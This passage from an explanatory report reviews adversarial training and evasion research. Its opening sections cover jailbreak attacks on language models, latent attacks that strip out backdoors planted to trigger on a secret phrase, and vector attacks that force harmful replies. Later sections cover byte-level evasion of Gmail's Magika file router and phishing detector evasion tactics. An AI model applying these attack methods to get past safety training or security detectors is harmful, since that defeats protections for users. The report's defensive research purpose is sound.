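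CAT and the added-string attack might exploit the same weakness in how the model begins to comply. Both use gradients to make a chosen harmful reply more likely, one by moving vectors and the other by choosing tokens. A model that learns to resist the vector changes may therefore also resist the added strings. This fits the results in *MixAT*, where vector training stopped most added strings but few rewritten requests. It fits Fu and Wang's results less well, because CAT protected four of their six models better against PAIR than against the same added-string attack.

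Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation, based on a much simpler model that predicts a number from N worked examples in its input. Training shifts the vectors of these examples by up to ε, and the test attack changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. They prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its input in each direction, and σ_min is the smallest. If the matrix stays the same, training with a larger ε lowers this limit. With every σᵢ equal to 1, raising ε from 0 to 0.5 lowers the expression by about 6%, and raising it to 1 halves it.

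The proof shows how training against changes to vectors can protect against changes to the input, but it leaves much of the transfer unexplained. The embedding matrix changes during training, so a larger ε may not lower the limit in practice. The attack in the proof alters existing examples, while a jailbreak can add text. The model also has a single simplified layer and does not represent harmful requests.

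The theory also predicts that training works better if the σᵢ are neither too large nor too small. Fu and Wang added a penalty to encourage this, and the share of Vicuna's answers that the judge preferred rose from 37% to 65%, while protection weakened slightly. But they also gave the safety examples a fifth of the weight they had in CAT, which could explain the improvement on its own. Making the penalty up to five times stronger had little consistent effect.

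*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 theoretical result by Fu and colleagues, in which training on added strings of one length protected against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. Ignoring constants, training on 20 tokens could help against about 400. So a defender may not need to train on every length an attacker could use, but this result doesn't explain why training on shifted vectors would protect against real tokens.

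Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that changes to hidden layers (latent attacks) reach the parts of the model that produce harmful behaviour, whatever wording triggers it. Their best evidence comes from five models that other researchers had trained to behave harmfully when a secret phrase appeared. Ordinary safety training mostly failed to remove this behaviour. Adding latent attacks to the training greatly reduced it in all five models, even though the training never included the secret phrases.

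Other results suggest that the training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent attacks to make models forget dangerous knowledge, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. On average, this restored 60% of the lost performance, compared with 75% for models trained to forget without latent attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a vector attack with no limit on its size could still make every model they had hardened give a harmful reply.

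## Detectors in use and the attackers they face

Researchers wrote EvadeML, AIMED and REPLICANT, so a detector hardened against one of these tools has trained on an approximation of the attacks criminals will use. Outsiders can rarely check how close the approximation is, because companies keep their detectors private and attackers don't publish their methods. Some of the best evidence comes from an authorised attack on Gmail and from phishing pages that a security company's detector had trouble classifying.

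### A few bytes in Gmail's file router

Running the most thorough malware scanners on every attachment would take too many resources, so Gmail first looks for known malware, then identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Magika, a neural network that Google has released publicly, does part of this sorting. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika with Gmail's permission.

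If Magika labels a malicious PDF as another file type, the PDF scanner may never receive it. The attacker then doesn't have to evade the scanner, so hardening it doesn't help. Magika's developers designed it for accuracy on ordinary files and said it wasn't built to resist attack.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues' attack uses the network's gradients to choose which of those bytes to change. When they ignored the rules of each format, changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of files. Most formats have room for comments or other data that don't affect how the file works, and when the attack kept the format intact, it needed 13 bytes to reach 90% on seven common formats. The two tests used different mixes of files, but keeping the format intact evidently added little to the attacker's work.

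The 90% figure refers to wrong labels from Magika and doesn't measure how much malware Gmail delivered. To test the whole system, the researchers sent one malicious PDF to an account they controlled, and it arrived. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise, and had to get it past several rule-based checks. The attack can therefore work against the whole system, but nobody knows how often it would.

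### A secret key instead of hardening

Nasr and colleagues tried adversarial training as one defence, using attacks that changed at most 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Each version resisted attacks within its own limit, but attacks that went beyond the limit soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with the 10-byte limit and below 90% with the 15-byte limit. The researchers point out that malware authors have no reason to change only a few bytes. The coverage argument predicts this failure for a distance limit, and here it occurred in a component of a working product.

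The attack was easy partly because Gmail used the same network that Google had published. Retraining the network from a different random start cut the success rate of 10-byte attacks from 90% to 35%. But an attacker can train several substitute networks and look for changes that fool all of them. With enough substitutes, the attack became nearly as effective as before.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each block of 16 bytes. One round leaves enough of the pattern for the network to learn from, while further rounds reduce accuracy. Without the key, an attacker can't easily predict how a changed byte will look to the network. An attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

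In their conclusion, Nasr and colleagues say the defence increased robustness by 75%, but they don't define the figure there, and it doesn't obviously follow from the main results. Attack success fell from 90% to 20%, which is a drop of 70 percentage points, or 78% of the original rate. The two rates come from attacks that changed different numbers of bytes, and the first attacker had the deployed network while the second had only substitutes. Some of the gain therefore comes from keeping the network private, which by itself had stopped many of the simpler attacks.

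The key doesn't make the network robust in the sense used for the PDF and Android detectors. An attacker who obtained the network and its key, or who could test a very large number of files, could still attack it directly. Nasr and colleagues wanted only to make Magika hard enough to fool that attackers would do better to try something else.

### Phishing pages near the decision boundary

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that very few real attackers are known to have used gradients to cause harm. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for such cases and found none. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate well-known brands to steal passwords.

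In July 2022, about 9,000 pages scored close to the detector's decision boundary, and the company's analysts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest, and Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. PromptRiskDB, an online collection of AI threat cases, gives these counts for the tactics:

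| What the tactic involves | Tactics, with counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The logo | Blurred (23), missing (13), replaced by a different one (12), stretched (11) | 59 |
| The company's name | Style of the name (25), name missing (16) | 41 |
| Other | Cropping (20), several forms or images (10), patterned background (8), obscured login (6), masking (3) | 47 |

The counts add up to 147, so if they describe the 100 published pages, many pages combined several tactics. About two thirds involve the logo or the company's name. An attacker can do any of this in an ordinary image editor, without knowing anything about the model.

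Some of these pages may not be deliberate disguises, since a phisher who copies a low-quality logo will produce a blurry page by accident. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. They found no sign of gradient-based attacks but say they can't rule them out.

The company's way of collecting pages also misses some attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that scores each page by comparing it with the genuine pages of many brands. The detector labels high-scoring pages as phishing and low-scoring pages as benign, and sends those in between to analysts. A phishing page disguised well enough to get a low score never reaches the analysts. If someone had used a powerful optimisation method, its most successful pages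 would be missing from a sample collected this way.

A disguise can also make the victim suspicious. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had evaded the detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts, while most people recognised others as fake. In the cost model built around an ideal instance, the ideal phishing page might be an exact copy of the brand's page, and the penalty for blurring the logo is the number of victims who notice. The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to that penalty.

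None of these studies tested whether hardening would help. Removing a logo, like putting a sticker on a road sign, changes one part of the picture a lot. Training against faint changes to every pixel might therefore give only partial protection.

### What attackers pay for

Most of the attacks described so far rely on feedback from the detector. EvadeML needs a score for each variant, and REPLICANT needs at least a verdict, but deployed systems may provide neither. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks that arrive in bulk, including repeated probing, and few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. Attackers don't get the verdict immediately and may not know that a model contributed to it.

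Probing also seems to work less well on real services than on research copies. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) reports that studies have claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries to an image classifier, but that attacks sent directly to commercial cloud services did worse.

Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an automated search. A criminal who has to pay staff might prefer the third-place team's method.

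Computing a disguise may be a small part of an attack's total cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable mark. AIMED would probably fail that requirement because its changes are uniform. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

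The Gmail attack shows that the difficulty of an attack also depends on the defender. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because a real attacker can't see inside the deployed model. Anyone could download Magika's model, which made the gradient attack relatively easy.

### Changing a website or changing its features

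Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, compared the two kinds of attack on the same phishing detectors. They built 18 detectors from two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features, which described a page's web address, its HTML code or both. They repeated the tests with 50 random samples of the data.

In their easiest attack, the attacker knows some of the features that the detector uses and guesses which edits to the address or the HTML might help, but never learns whether they worked. On a dataset called δPhish, editing both the address and the HTML cut the detection rate of a logistic regression model from 86% to 36%, and lowered the rates of a random forest and a neural network from about 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, Zenodo, these edits had no statistically detectable effect on the random forest. These results are for detectors that used both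 address and HTML features.

Guessing can also make an attack easier to detect. A random forest that used only web addresses caught 56% of the original phishing pages in δPhish but about 84% of the edited ones, because the edits happened to make the addresses look more suspicious.

The researchers also simulated attackers who could alter features inside the detector. Some attackers altered them before the detector checked that the values were consistent, which amounts to a constrained feature-space attack. Others altered them after the check, without that constraint, and defeated most of the detectors that used both kinds of features.

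For the constrained attack, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan had to predict how an edit to a page would change its features, and some predictions were wrong. The predicted feature changes usually did more damage than the corresponding website edits by an attacker who knew part of the extraction software. The two did about the same damage to the random forest on δPhish, and the real edits did more damage to the neural network on Zenodo. A feature-space test can therefore overstate or understate the danger even when it is designed around particular edits. The study didn't use adversarial training, so it doesn't show how well training on either kind of attack would have hardened the detectors.

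Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan argue that feature-space attacks become realistic if the attacker can write to the detector's memory, for example on a hacked computer that runs the detector locally. Such an attacker can alter the features without building a page that produces them. But someone with this much access might change the detector's verdict instead, so such access makes feature-space attacks realistic only in fairly unusual cases.

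### Evasion that reaches users

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), a larger study of real phishing pages, reports a manual review of 6,000 detection failures that also found simple tactics. Some attackers defeated detectors that identify a brand by its logo by leaving the logo out. Others imitated legitimate sites or exploited the steps before the model's decision. According to the study, detectors with a fixed list of logos can also become outdated when companies redesign their logos, even without an attack.

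*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the companies' security layers. Some of the attackers used cloaking, which typically shows a harmless page to automated scanners and the phishing page to the intended victim. A classifier that receives the harmless page has nothing malicious to detect, so hardening it against altered features can't help. The scanner has to reach the phishing page first, and Boulila and colleagues built CrawlerBox to do this.

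Their sample leaves out messages that fooled every recipient, because nobody would have reported them. The earlier phishing sample also lacks low-scoring pages, so the evidence probably underrepresents the most skilled attackers. It does show that crude methods still work, so a defender who prepares only for optimised attacks may neglect the common ones.

Researchers can seldom tell from a collection of evasive pages what a differently hardened detector would have caught. A company could save the pages and run them through an ordinary and a hardened detector set to the same false-alarm rate. The sample would have to include phishing pages that the original detector caught as well as ones it missed. If it included only the missed pages, almost any new detector would look better, because the original had failed on every one. Even a fair test would cover only the tactics that attackers chose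 against the original detector, and they might choose others once the company had replaced it.
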